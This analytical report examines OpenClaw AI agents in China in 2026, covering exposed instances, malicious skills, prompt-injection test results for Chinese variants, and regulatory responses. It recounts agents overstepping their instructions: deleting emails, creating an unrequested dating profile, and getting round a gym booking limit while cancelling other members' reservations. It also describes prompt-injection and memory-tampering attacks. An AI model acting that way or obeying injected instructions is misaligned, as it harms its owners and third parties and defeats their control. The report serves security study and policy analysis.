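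For people who installed OpenClaw on 6 March, the 30-day and 90-day checks would fall on 5 April and 4 June. The first would show who had left when the novelty or the free credits ran out, and the second would show who had made a habit of it. If the share of Chinese users still active at 90 days was close to the American share, the craze brought in users about as committed as American enthusiasts, and the later fall came mainly from a lack of newcomers.

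Tencent and Alibaba could work out part of this from their server rentals, and model companies could do it from the API keys that OpenClaw uses, if they excluded scheduled calls. OpenAI could publish the same figures by country for Codex and Dots. Its weekly totals, like the scans, don't show whether the same people come back each week.

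## What went wrong, and whether mass installation made it worse

In 2026 researchers found many ways to take over OpenClaw or mislead it, but few of the people it harmed have described what happened under their own names. The weaknesses were largely the same in China and the West because people in both places ran the same code. Installations differed in how they were set up, what they were connected to and whether anyone kept them up to date. China's installation desks and one-click services affected all three, for better or worse.

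Security companies broadly agreed about the risks. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, compares their assessments and concludes that OpenClaw's problems are structural. Microsoft recommended, as a minimum, a separate virtual machine and logins with few privileges. Trend Micro told companies to guard OpenClaw as strictly as their main servers, and CrowdStrike warned that the agent's wide access to tools makes prompt injection more damaging. These companies sell security products, so they had some reason to sound worried. Their advice was also well beyond most beginners.

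### Open instances and flaws in the code

The Gateway is closed to outsiders by default, so an exposed instance usually results from a choice by its owner, a hired installer or a cloud company. The journalist Brian Krebs wrote about the problem on 8 March (Krebs on Security, 2026). *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that Krebs revealed hundreds of control pages open to the internet that leaked complete configuration files. These files contained API keys, which let a stranger use AI models at the owner's expense, and login tokens for other services.

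Users also depended on the security of the sites their agents joined. Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in late January, is a social network for AI agents. On 1 February, 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Owners could not have prevented this by configuring OpenClaw correctly.

One of the most serious flaws in OpenClaw's own code, catalogued as CVE-2026-25253, could give an attacker control of the agent, and through it the whole computer, if the user clicked a malicious link. Zheng and colleagues present it as an example of an actual breach, but they describe only the flaw and mention no victim or loss.

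The flaw affected versions before 2026.1.29, a release that came out at the end of January, five weeks before people queued in Shenzhen. Anyone who got an up-to-date copy there never had it, so beginners were safer from this flaw than the early adopters, who were mostly programmers and enthusiasts. When those early adopters were at risk, Censys was finding more exposed instances in the United States than in China.

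Instances kept off the public internet were still at risk. In *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, Wang and colleagues cite a report by the company Oasis Security that a malicious web page could hijack an agent on the user's own machine during ordinary browsing. The user didn't have to install a plug-in or approve anything.

Some of the trouble came from code that OpenClaw's developers hadn't written. In early 2026 attackers obtained the publishing login of a maintainer of Axios, a programming library, and released a version that installed remote-control software. Zheng and colleagues report that this affected machines set up to run OpenClaw, and that the security firm OneSEC found evidence that the malicious code had run. This comes closer to confirming an infection than most reports about OpenClaw do, but Zheng and colleagues don't say how many owners were affected.

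Counts of OpenClaw's flaws vary too much to be a good measure of its safety. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit that found an average of three to five new security issues in each release over three months. At that spring's pace of about two releases a day, this would be roughly 190 to 310 issues in a month. But OpenClaw's maintainers complain about false alarms. They say they had received 109 reports marked critical, of which they published 14 and closed 95 as invalid. Some of these listed an agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, although it is an intended feature.

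An outside audit gives some support to the project's assessment of its own work. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises the audit by the security company Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. In some cases, the permissions for a job didn't carry over correctly from one step to the next. The auditors also stressed that an owner's withdrawal of an agent's access should take effect even in the middle of a job. OpenClaw fixed everything that needed action. The audit was part of a programme run by OpenAI, which also funds the OpenClaw Foundation.

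### Harmful skills

A harmful skill can do damage without exploiting a flaw in OpenClaw, because the user installs it willingly. In January, researchers at Cisco tested a third-party skill and found that it sent out data and gave the agent instructions without the user's knowledge. Koi Security then documented a larger wave of malicious skills, which it called ClawHavoc. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several more, including two that steal data from Macs, which many enthusiasts had bought to run their agents.

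It is hard to say how common such skills are. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis that used three tools to scan 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub, OpenClaw's official marketplace. Of the skills flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one tool and just 0.69% by all three. The tools check for different things. VirusTotal mainly searches for bundled malware, while SkillSpector assesses the meaning of a skill's text, since ordinary sentences can do harm without any malware. Wang and colleagues cite Cisco's finding that 26% of about 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability, but that figure doesn't measure how many were malicious, because a vulnerability may be a developer's careless mistake.

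Zheng and colleagues advise beginners to install skills only from ClawHub and to run an automatic checker on them first. This is probably better than taking skills from strangers' websites. But the scanning study covered ClawHub itself, and its results suggest that any single checker will miss a lot.

A stronger defence would be skill signing, which lets a program verify who published a skill and whether anyone has altered it. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) reports that none of the platforms tested, including OpenClaw and NemoClaw, had signing or a secure vault for passwords and keys. SeClaw, a variant designed for security, had eight of the study's 11 defences in some form, partly because it offers fewer features to attack.

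Users in China could get the same skills, because QClaw was compatible with ClawHub and also had Tencent's own gallery. A company can check skills more thoroughly than a retiree can, but a bad skill that it approves could reach a very large number of people within a day.

### Prompt injection

There are many demonstrations of prompt injection but few known victims. The cryptocurrency site rekt.news mentions a researcher who used an email to extract a user's private key in five minutes. A private key is a secret file that can unlock accounts or digital money.

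OpenClaw's own defences did little in the tests that Zheng and colleagues review. In one test of 47 attack scenarios, they stopped an average of 17% of attacks. In another, on a live instance, attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time, rising to between 64% and 74% after the researchers tampered with the agent's skills, its stored knowledge or the files that define its identity. This tampering is especially bad for non-technical users, because the agent consults the altered files again on later jobs and these users have little reason to open them.

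These are laboratory results, and real attacks may be rarer or just harder to notice. Someone whose bank password is stolen can't easily tell whether the thief got it from an agent, a fake website or a leaked database.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Few users have described such cases under their own names. One is Summer Yue, whose agent began deleting emails after it lost her instruction to wait. Another is Jack Luo, a computer science student who had set his agent to explore what it could do and to connect to sites such as Moltbook. News reports in February said Luo had discovered that the agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches. Luo hadn't asked for this and said the profile did not reflect him authentically.

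Sometimes the person harmed doesn't have an agent. When AFP examined prominent MoltMatch profiles, it found at least one that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a test by the security company Aikido in which an OpenClaw agent got around a gym's seven-day booking limit in nine of ten runs. In two of those runs, it also cancelled another member's reservation. Nobody lost a real booking, but an owner who saw only the confirmation would have thought the agent had done a good job.

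An audit of the program, then called Clawdbot, points to the same weakness. The agent passed 58.9% of all checks but none of those on misunderstood intentions and unsafe assumptions.

The Chinese accounts are mostly anonymous. Zheng and colleagues, who work in Guangzhou, describe a user who asked OpenClaw to organise old emails and lost many of them because the agent classified them as expired. Another user asked for a database backup and lost logs that were still needed. The paper gives no names, dates or places, so these may be illustrations rather than real cases. Thorbecke noticed the helpers who charged people to recover deleted files, which is better evidence that such losses happened in China, though nobody counted the customers.

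### Fraud, bills and the "lobster victims"

The clearest case of fraud exploited OpenClaw's name. When Steinberger renamed the project in January, scammers took over its old account names within about ten seconds and promoted a fake cryptocurrency that reached $16 million, according to rekt.news. That figure seems to be the currency's total value at its peak, so buyers probably lost less.

In China's installation trade, a customer who pays a stranger 150 yuan to install OpenClaw remotely gives that person control of the computer and often an API key. A dishonest installer could copy the key or leave a backdoor on the computer. There seem to be no well-documented cases of this, even though the trade handled thousands of orders.

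Reports of surprise bills are easier to find, but their details are often doubtful. The best-known Chinese example is still the TMTPost columnist's story of the misconfigured API key. Zheng and colleagues mention a simple query that used "millions of tokens" and cost as much as several hundred dollars. At $5 per million tokens, $300 pays for 60 million, so either the query was much larger than they suggest or the model was unusually expensive.

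A harmful skill can also run up costs without stealing anything. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which one such skill made the agent run repeated checks, multiplying its token use by six or seven. That increase would raise the cheap agent's monthly token bill in the earlier example from 74 yuan to about 440–520 yuan.

The phrase "lobster victims" may cover people who lost files, received large bills or simply paid for something they couldn't use. The Wire China reports that their backlash prompted Chinese regulators to act, though nobody had counted the complaints.

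### Were the Chinese versions safer?

The most detailed comparison, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, April 2026), tested OpenClaw and five Chinese products built on it. The researchers came from Xidian University and the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom, and had no connection with the other Wang's survey. They wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories that follow the stages of a break-in, from looking around a computer to stealing passwords, sending data out and destroying files. They counted an attack as successful if the agent complied.

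The second column below gives the results for all 205 cases. The third leaves out the two categories in which the attacker only gathers information about a computer or network, and the last covers only stolen logins and secret transfers of data. The figures in the last two columns are sums of the published category counts.

| Agent, with its model where known | All cases (205) | Without information gathering (162) | Theft of logins or data (29) |
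|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | 33 (16%) | 12 (7%) | 1 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | 40 (20%) | 14 (9%) | 0 |
| OpenClaw, Kimi K2.5 | 50 (24%) | 24 (15%) | 7 |
| ArkClaw | 61 (30%) | 32 (20%) | 5 |
| Kimi Claw, Kimi K2.5 | 84 (41%) | 50 (31%) | 2 |
| AutoClaw, GLM-4.6V | 102 (50%) | 67 (41%) | 10 |
| QClaw, Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 (55%) | 75 (46%) | 24 |

Four of the five Chinese products did worse than the original, and MiniMax's MaxClaw did better. The overall rates exaggerate the danger because many of the successful "attacks" were commands that technicians use everyday, such as one that displays a computer's network settings. But excluding the information-gathering categories doesn't change the products' ranking.

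Part of the gap comes from the models, since more attacks succeeded against OpenClaw when it ran on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 than on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The fairest comparison is between OpenClaw and Kimi Claw, Moonshot's packaged version, on the same model. In that test, 50 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw and 84 against Kimi Claw. Moonshot's additions seem to have made the agent more likely to act. For example, eight of 12 attempts to spread to other machines on the network succeeded against Kimi Claw, compared with one against OpenClaw.

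Yet Kimi Claw was better at preventing the theft of logins and data, which is probably what an ordinary owner fears most. It allowed two of those 29 attacks, while OpenClaw allowed seven. One likely reason is that Moonshot's website blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms. This filter is crude, and the researchers warn that attackers can evade it by disguising their wording, but beginners get it without having to set anything up.

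QClaw's result is the most worrying because so many beginners had tried it. It allowed 24 of the 29 thefts, despite a Tencent security layer that was supposed to isolate it. The researchers credit QClaw with resisting attacks at the stage where an agent uses its tools, reporting only 17 successful attacks in 84 cases, but their own category counts add up to 47. The 17 looks like a copying error because it is the same as MaxClaw's figure, so QClaw probably didn't resist these attacks well either.

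The test measured how often an agent obeyed a harmful request, but not how easily a stranger could send it one. QClaw received instructions through the owner's WeChat account, which most strangers can't use, although they could still hide instructions in a web page or file. The test also didn't account for differences between the machines agents ran on. A destructive command does less harm on a rented server with no personal data than on a family's only laptop, and the two worst performers, QClaw and AutoClaw, ran on the user's own computer.

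### Beginners and standard setups

Zheng and colleagues say people without technical skills are at greater risk because they don't recognise the danger, can't find clear advice about what to do, and often can't follow the advice they do find. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher, similarly told Fortune (2026) in February that OpenClaw's developers were trying to keep users informed, but that most average users were unlikely to fully understand the problems. Tencent's engineers could help a retiree install the software in a few minutes, but that wasn't enough time to teach them how to recognise and deal with the risks.

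Installation by a company can also reduce the risk. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists what determines how serious an attack can be: whether several people share the agent, outsiders can reach it, it runs third-party skills, or it has access to sensitive accounts. A cloud company can settle most of these in advance for every customer, but the customer still decides whether to connect an email account or a bank login.

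One-click deployment came close to Microsoft's minimum advice, because the rented server held none of the owner's files unless the owner copied them there. In this respect, an American enthusiast who installed OpenClaw on an everyday laptop was less protected than a beginner in Chengdu who used Tencent's one-click service. Tencent's engineers installed the program directly on the laptops that people in the Shenzhen queue had brought, so those users didn't get this protection.

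A standard setup can repeat one mistake thousands of times. If a cloud company's template left the Gateway open, every customer who didn't change it would be exposed. The scans suggest this usually didn't happen, since Tencent's cloud had far fewer exposed instances than reported users, and China had fewer exposed instances per person than the United States. But the scans don't measure how many instances were running, so the share exposed is unknown.

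A cloud company can also patch thousands of copies at once, whereas a home user has to notice that an update exists. But the company may have reason to delay updates. After OpenClaw's update of 24 March broke Tencent's WeChat connector, a cautious engineer might well have wanted to test the next one for a week before passing it on, which would also have delayed any security fixes in it.

Without reliable user numbers, nobody can compare the harm per user in the two countries, which would be the obvious way to settle the question. Suppose 100 people in China had lost important files. That would be one in 1,000 if 100,000 people used OpenClaw there, but fewer than one in 10,000 if everyone who tried QClaw counts as a user.

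The number of people harmed is just as uncertain, partly because incidents become public in different ways in the two countries. In the United States, security companies publicise what they find to attract customers, and users such as Yue post about their accidents. In China, most of the evidence comes from official warnings, anonymous stories and the existence of a trade in removing the software. A longer list of American incidents may therefore reflect only more public reporting.

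The evidence fits the view that mass installation brought the same dangers to people less able to recognise or recover from them. It doesn't show that the typical Chinese installation was more dangerous than the typical American one. How people installed the program probably mattered more than their country. Running an agent on a main laptop with full access to email was unwise in both countries.

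### What version 2.0 secured

OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, dealt with several of these problems. According to TechSpot, the program now asks for passwords and keys in a masked form, which keeps them out of the chat history and the text sent to the model. Users can instead keep them in the password manager 1Password. OpenClaw also shows where a plug-in comes from before installing it, and limits the agent's access to files outside its workspace. A user's approval of an automated task now expires if the task's behaviour changes. This might have helped someone like Luo, whose agent moved from exploring websites to arranging dates.

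The Register criticised OpenClaw 2.0's security in a review that ClawBeat summarises in *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). It pointed out that OpenClaw stores the protected passwords and keys unencrypted, so anyone who gets into the machine's files can read them. The sandbox for untrusted code was still off by default, and the new shared sessions, in which several people use one agent, had no firm barriers at the network or file-system level. The Register concluded that the release made OpenClaw easier to install without "bringing security by default along with that accessibility".

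Zheng and colleagues had written in June that OpenClaw had used the sandbox by default since the spring. The two accounts may both be right, because the default worked only if the machine already had the extra software the sandbox needs. Programmers may well have that software, but beginners, who most needed the sandbox, probably don't.

The improvements also don't help anyone who never installs them. Many people in China lost interest in their agents before August but may not have switched them off. A forgotten instance on a rented server can keep running with the flaws it had in the spring, and with a working password to its owner's inbox, as long as someone keeps paying for the server.

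## How Chinese authorities responded

Chinese authorities started warning people about OpenClaw within a week of the Shenzhen queue, but they didn't ban the public from using it. They kept it off many government and bank computers, and by the end of September they had published a policy on agents, a safety framework and guidance for judges. Most of these measures carry no penalties. The main exception, a set of rules that took effect on 15 July, applies to emotional chatbots rather than to agents that carry out tasks.

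| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 10–22 March | Public warnings and guidelines on OpenClaw | Advice |
| March | Notices to government agencies, state-owned companies and banks | Internal orders, binding on staff |
| 8 May | Implementation Opinions on AI agents | Policy document, with no penalties of its own |
| July | Industry pact on agents and personal data | Voluntary |
| 15 July | Rules on human-like interaction services, issued on 10 April | Binding, with fines |
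| 7 September | Supreme People's Court's opinion on AI disputes | Guidance for courts on applying existing law |
| 14 September | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Voluntary guidance |

### The March warnings

On 10 March, China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, issued an alert about OpenClaw. China Daily (2026) reports that CNCERT called the program's default security settings "extremely fragile" and warned that attackers who found a way in could easily take full control. It also warned that prompt injection through a web page could make the agent reveal keys stored on the user's device. CNCERT advised people to tighten network controls, be strict about where plug-ins came from and install security updates.

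The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) followed the next day. Its vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts" for offices, IT departments, personal assistants and financial trading. According to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026), users should take updates from the official source, limit the program's exposure to the internet and give it only the permissions it needs. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* lists several of the don'ts:

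- using copies of the program from third parties
- using an administrator account during installation
- adding skills that ask for passwords
- switching off the logs that record what the agent does

The advice was sensible but hard to reconcile with what companies were selling. The database's staff warned that connecting OpenClaw to a messaging app could give it too much power to read, change and delete files. Two days earlier, Tencent had begun testing QClaw, whose main attraction was its link to WeChat. The staff had written the advice with agent companies and security firms, so at least part of the industry knew about the concern.

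On 13 March the Ministry of Public Security centre that had counted 200,000 OpenClaw installations worldwide also issued a warning. Cui (2026) reports in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* that the centre said the default configuration let any outside address connect without a login. OpenClaw's documentation describes the opposite default. The centre may have been describing the installations it could find online, which were by definition the open ones, or ready-made packages with looser settings. Its warning that agents could ignore their users' instructions and delete data was better supported.

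The most detailed advice came on 22 March from CNCERT and an industry body, the Cyberspace Security Association of China. They told individuals to install OpenClaw only on a separate device, a virtual machine or an isolated container, and never on an everyday work computer. Tencent's engineers had done roughly the opposite for the people in the Shenzhen queue. The guidelines also asked cloud companies to carry out security assessments and strengthen their servers' basic protection.

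But CNCERT and the association also advised people not to store or process sensitive personal data in OpenClaw. Someone who followed this advice literally couldn't connect a mailbox, calendar or bank account, and would have little reason to keep using the program.

Published software flaws and the speed of installation, both of which CNCERT mentioned, are more likely reasons for the first alerts than the backlash from "lobster victims", to which The Wire China attributes the regulators' action. CNCERT issued its warning four days after the Shenzhen queue, when most newcomers had hardly had time to lose files or receive a large bill. The backlash may have prompted later measures.

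### Restrictions in state offices, subsidies for companies

In the same week, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices about OpenClaw. The main account is a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, which The Star in Malaysia published as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some notices barred staff from installing the program on office computers or on personal phones that used the company's network, while others allowed it with prior approval. Several required staff who had already installed it to inform their superiors, who would arrange a security check and perhaps have it removed.

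Bloomberg reported, from a single source, that the ban extended to the families of military personnel. The authorities hadn't published the notices, and the MIIT and the commission that supervises state-owned companies didn't immediately answer Bloomberg's questions. Some offices could still use OpenClaw with permission, so headlines about a ban on government computers were too simple.

At its annual technology conference, the central bank called for a "proactive yet prudent" approach to AI in finance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, said it would start trials of standards for trustworthy agents in late March.

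Longgang was still collecting comments on its draft subsidies for OpenClaw development. On 11 March, the day the MIIT's database published its advice, the state-backed National Supercomputing Internet offered every user 10 million free tokens for OpenClaw, valid for two weeks. This allowance would cover the input for about eight of the 30-call jobs in the monthly bill example.

The responses differed partly because these bodies have different jobs. CNCERT and the vulnerability database look for security problems, whereas a district government wants start-ups and has an "AI Plus" target to meet. They were also dealing with different groups, since the restrictions protected data on the state's own computers, while most subsidies went to private companies that built things with agents. A bank could forbid its clerks in Shenzhen to run OpenClaw while a start-up in the same city applied for money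 to develop it.

The two policies could support each other. Wuxi's subsidies required security measures similar to those the MIIT advised, such as giving each agent as little access as possible. Prior approval may also have allowed civil servants in Futian to use their "civic lobsters", although no published notice confirms this.

Timing probably mattered too, because Longgang and Wuxi published their offers on 7 and 9 March, before CNCERT's alert, and so didn't have to defy a national warning. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technology "with extraordinary speed", but that the adoption of OpenClaw and similar tools was still outpacing them.

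### What the Implementation Opinions mean for an ordinary user

Two months later, the national government combined promotion and control in one document. On 8 May the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued the Implementation Opinions on AI agents with the MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "implementation guidelines", which is a fair description of their legal force because they set out what officials and companies should work towards but contain no fines and no compliance deadline for companies.

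Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) translates an official interview in which a CAC official names the risks that prompted the Opinions: leaks of private data, actions beyond what the user authorised, and loss of control over an agent's behaviour. The official also presents the Opinions as a way to carry out "AI Plus" and repeats its target of over 70% adoption by 2027. Of the Opinions' 38 numbered points, ten deal with safety and governance, and 19 list uses to promote, from farming to courts.

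Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes a full translation, shows that much of the safety part is still a plan. The agencies often promise to "explore" or "research" a safeguard rather than require it. Four points matter most to someone with an agent on a laptop or phone.

**Who decides (point 6).** The agencies call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may take alone. In the iPad errand, for example, an agent might be free to search the mailbox, need permission to message the brother and have to leave buying a second iPad to the user. The Opinions themselves don't assign specific actions to these categories. Geopolitechs lists the practical questions this leaves open, such as whether an agent may pay, delete files or email a customer automatically.

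The document calls for someone to define the boundary between agents and users. Pan Helin, an expert on an MIIT committee, went further in the state-run Global Times, saying that the document itself "clearly defines" that boundary (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*).

Under point 6 of the Opinions, users also keep the right to know what an agent is doing and the final say over its autonomous actions, and an agent must not go beyond what they have authorised. Pan describes this as a right of veto. A veto is much less useful after an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. To make it work, a company would have to make the agent ask for approval first, which makes it slower to use, or build in a way to undo its actions. The Opinions don't specify which.

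In point 7, on traceable behaviour, the agencies say they want agents to follow built-in rules, and they propose exploring blockchain and other technologies to keep verifiable records of what agents do. The records are for "key application scenarios", so a household agent might not need them. They would still have helped the Chinese users whose agents reportedly deleted old emails, at least by showing which emails were deleted.

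**Skills and other add-ons (point 9).** This point covers the models, outside services and extension tools that an agent uses, and includes a proposed system for sharing warnings about them. It doesn't require publishers to sign their skills, so for now users depend on whatever checks a marketplace chooses to make.

**Two levels of control (point 11).** The level depends on what the agent is for and how much damage it could do:

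| | Sensitive sectors and key industries | Lower-risk uses, such as everyday entertainment and office work |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the lead | The CAC and the regulator for the sector, which decide what agents may be used for | Companies, platforms and industry bodies |
| Main controls | Filing with the authorities, testing and product recalls | Self-assessment, reporting of information, platform rules and industry self-regulation |

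Most of what people did with their agents falls in the right-hand column, which requires only self-assessment. That makes it easy to launch a consumer agent, but it relies on companies to find their own faults. QClaw's poor results in the Xidian University tests came out in April, a month before the agencies decided that self-assessment was enough for such products.

The division also suits packaged agents better than OpenClaw itself. A company that sells an agent for reading medical scans knows which sector it is in, but no company has decided in advance what OpenClaw is for, and the same person can use it to tidy a calendar and trade shares. The Opinions don't explain who would file or test such an agent. Platform rules come closest to an answer, because they could apply to the cloud company that rents out the server or the marketplace that offers the trading skill.

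### The rules that took effect on 15 July

The Opinions are separate from the rules that took effect on 15 July, though accounts of Chinese policy sometimes confuse the two. The July rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, are binding on companies. The CAC and four other central government bodies issued them on 10 April, four weeks before the Opinions. The heading of the Japanese translation published by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa (2026) identifies them as a joint ministerial order, No. 21.

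The Interim Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of speech to keep up an emotional relationship with the user. They expressly exclude work assistants, customer service, question-answering and education when these involve no continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The measures would therefore not apply to QClaw when it responds to a command to find a spreadsheet.

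Companies offering services covered by the rules may not provide virtual partners or virtual family members to minors. They must remind people after every two hours of continuous use, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life appears to be at risk. They must also submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that companies have submitted these assessments.

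The fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or refusal to correct a violation, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health. These sums are small for a company like ByteDance, but the authorities can also order a company to stop the service.

Large platforms acted before the deadline. Tencent removed user-made characters from Yuanbao in June. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced similar closures in early July. Doubao's feature went offline on 15 July, and its users had until 15 October to save their conversations. Some users protested because they were losing companions they had talked to for a long time.

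Doubao and Qwen mainly shut down chatbot personas. English-language media called these "AI agents" in headlines because the word *zhinengti* covers both. In June ByteDance had started selling a professional Doubao plan with agent capabilities, and all three companies went on to expand their office agents.

The platforms seem to have removed more than the rules required. According to Stanciuc, people had used the features to build tutors and assistants as well as companions, and an ordinary tutor would probably have qualified for the education exemption. One possible reason is that the rules are unclear about what they cover. The Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the Interim Measures need better definitions of their main concepts and of who counts as a regulated party. Closing the whole feature would be cheaper for a company than sorting millions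 of characters into permitted and forbidden ones.

An internet analyst quoted by Ma and Zhang thought the platforms also wanted to spend less on features that earned little. Doubao told users only that it was making product adjustments. The rules' effective date strongly suggests that the rules contributed to the closures, but nobody outside the companies knows how much each reason mattered.

### A safety framework and industry pacts

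In September the authorities paid much more attention to agents that carry out tasks. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, having drafted it under the CAC's guidance. The committee had published the earlier versions in 2024 and 2025 (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

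The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes how work assistants, personal assistants and agent phones have become easier to use and spread from a few professional settings to the general public, much as happened in the lobster craze. The committee added an appendix of about nine pages in the Chinese text on managing the risks of agents, and a chapter of safety guidelines that runs from building a model to using the finished application. It also warned that AI had begun to improve itself, and that people might lose the ability to predict or control the speed and direction of its development.

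Companies are not legally required to follow the framework, but regulators may still use it to judge them. In a state television interview, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can use when they inspect a company. A company that ignored it might therefore find it harder to persuade an inspector that it had been careful. Wen also said that agents have their own place in the new version because what they do online can now have effects in the physical world.

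Another state television report, 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), describes a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. In the same report, six months after the queues, Wang Zhiwei, an official from a CAC technical centre, acknowledged that parts of this system were missing. Wang said that regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails still needed to be developed. All three problems matter for agents, and backdoors matter especially for OpenClaw, with its thousands of volunteer-written skills.

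Companies had made some promises of their own by then. In July an industry association released a pact on how agents collect, process and use personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) names Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcengine, among the 31 initial signatories. Tencent, Ant Group, Baidu and others signed a separate pact on mini-programs, such as the one that linked QClaw to WeChat.

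The July pacts are the kind of self-regulation that the Opinions encourage for lower-risk agents. They could be useful because the signatories include the companies that set up many of China's lobsters. But the pacts work only if companies follow them, and someone whose agent leaks a contact list couldn't count on them for compensation.

### Who is liable when an agent causes harm

Courts decide compensation. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court published an opinion of 24 articles on disputes involving AI. China has no general AI law, so the court explained how judges should apply the Civil Code and other existing laws, according to its announcement. The court's newspaper reported that a member of the court committee that reviewed the draft described it as a normative document, which means it guides judges but isn't a new statute.

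A court must find a developer, provider or user at fault before holding them liable, unless a law imposes stricter liability. *规则转译* (Sun Haoliang, 2026), an article in the state-run Legal Daily, lists what judges should consider: the setting, how autonomous and transparent the system is, how serious and widespread the harm could be, and whether preventing it was technically possible.

Suppose a packaged agent reads an email with hidden instructions and sends its owner's bank statements to a thief. The owner could argue that the company knew about prompt injection and let the agent send attachments without asking. The company could reply that no known defence stops every attack. Under the court's approach, both the agent's autonomy and the available safeguards would matter, but the opinion doesn't specify how much weight to give each. The owner could also be the defendant, for example if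 the agent cancelled another gym member's booking.

Sun explains that product liability covers AI products in physical form that directly affect people's safety or property, such as self-driving cars, and depends on whether the product was defective. A court might treat a "lobster box" with a preinstalled agent this way, but apply the ordinary fault rule to the same software downloaded from the internet.

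According to the court newspaper's summary, courts may find that people who provide free open-source code, and openly explain its functions and security risks, are not liable. This would seem to protect OpenClaw's contributors, since the project publishes long warnings about prompt injection. However, the provision is in the part of the opinion on intellectual property disputes, so it is less clear that it would apply if an agent deleted someone's files. It also doesn't obviously protect a company that builds a paid product on free code.

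*用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (Fang Jianzhong, 2026), a commentary by a professor in Hangzhou, concludes that the rules on establishing fault and on the scope of exemptions for open and closed models are still hard to apply. The court deliberately left some other questions open, including whether AI-generated work can have copyright, and plans to use example cases to guide judges until it has more experience. Users could therefore learn more from the first well-publicised case about an agent that emptied someone's inbox than from the opinion.

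### What the authorities have enforced

The largest enforcement figure comes from Shanghai, whose internet regulator announced on 26 June that it had removed more than 14,000 non-compliant agents from platforms. Ma and Zhang mention agents on MiniMax's platform that facilitated sports gambling, and describe wider problems such as fake official accounts, vulgar role-play and unauthorised collection of personal data. Most of these sound like chatbot personas, so the total is not evidence of a campaign against OpenClaw. The announcement also came before the July rules took effect.

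The notices to state bodies directly affected employees, but nobody has published how many copies of OpenClaw were removed as a result. The court's opinion and Framework 3.0 are too recent to have much of a track record. None of the reported cases involves a penalty for a company whose task-performing agent leaked data or destroyed files.

The state intervened most forcefully over the ownership of an agent company. Just over two weeks before the Opinions appeared, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* interprets this as a sign that Beijing now regards agents as strategically sensitive. In a December 2025 Global Times article, an expert had presented the same deal as a sign of China's capacity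 for innovation.

### "Deploy first", or stricter than it looks?

The newsletter Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". By its account, officials accept that agents bring risks but don't want to miss the economic opportunity, so they let companies release products and adjust the rules as problems appear. It adds that many Chinese experts find American fears of runaway agents exaggerated, because people can always limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions. The warning about self-improving AI in Framework 3.0 suggests that official opinion had become less relaxed by September, at least on paper.

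For consumer agents, events in 2026 mostly support this reading. Companies kept offering OpenClaw after the March warnings, and Baidu released DuMate the same day CNCERT published its guidelines. The Opinions placed everyday use under the lighter controls. A person who ignored all the advice and gave an agent a bank login on the family laptop risked losing money but not being fined.

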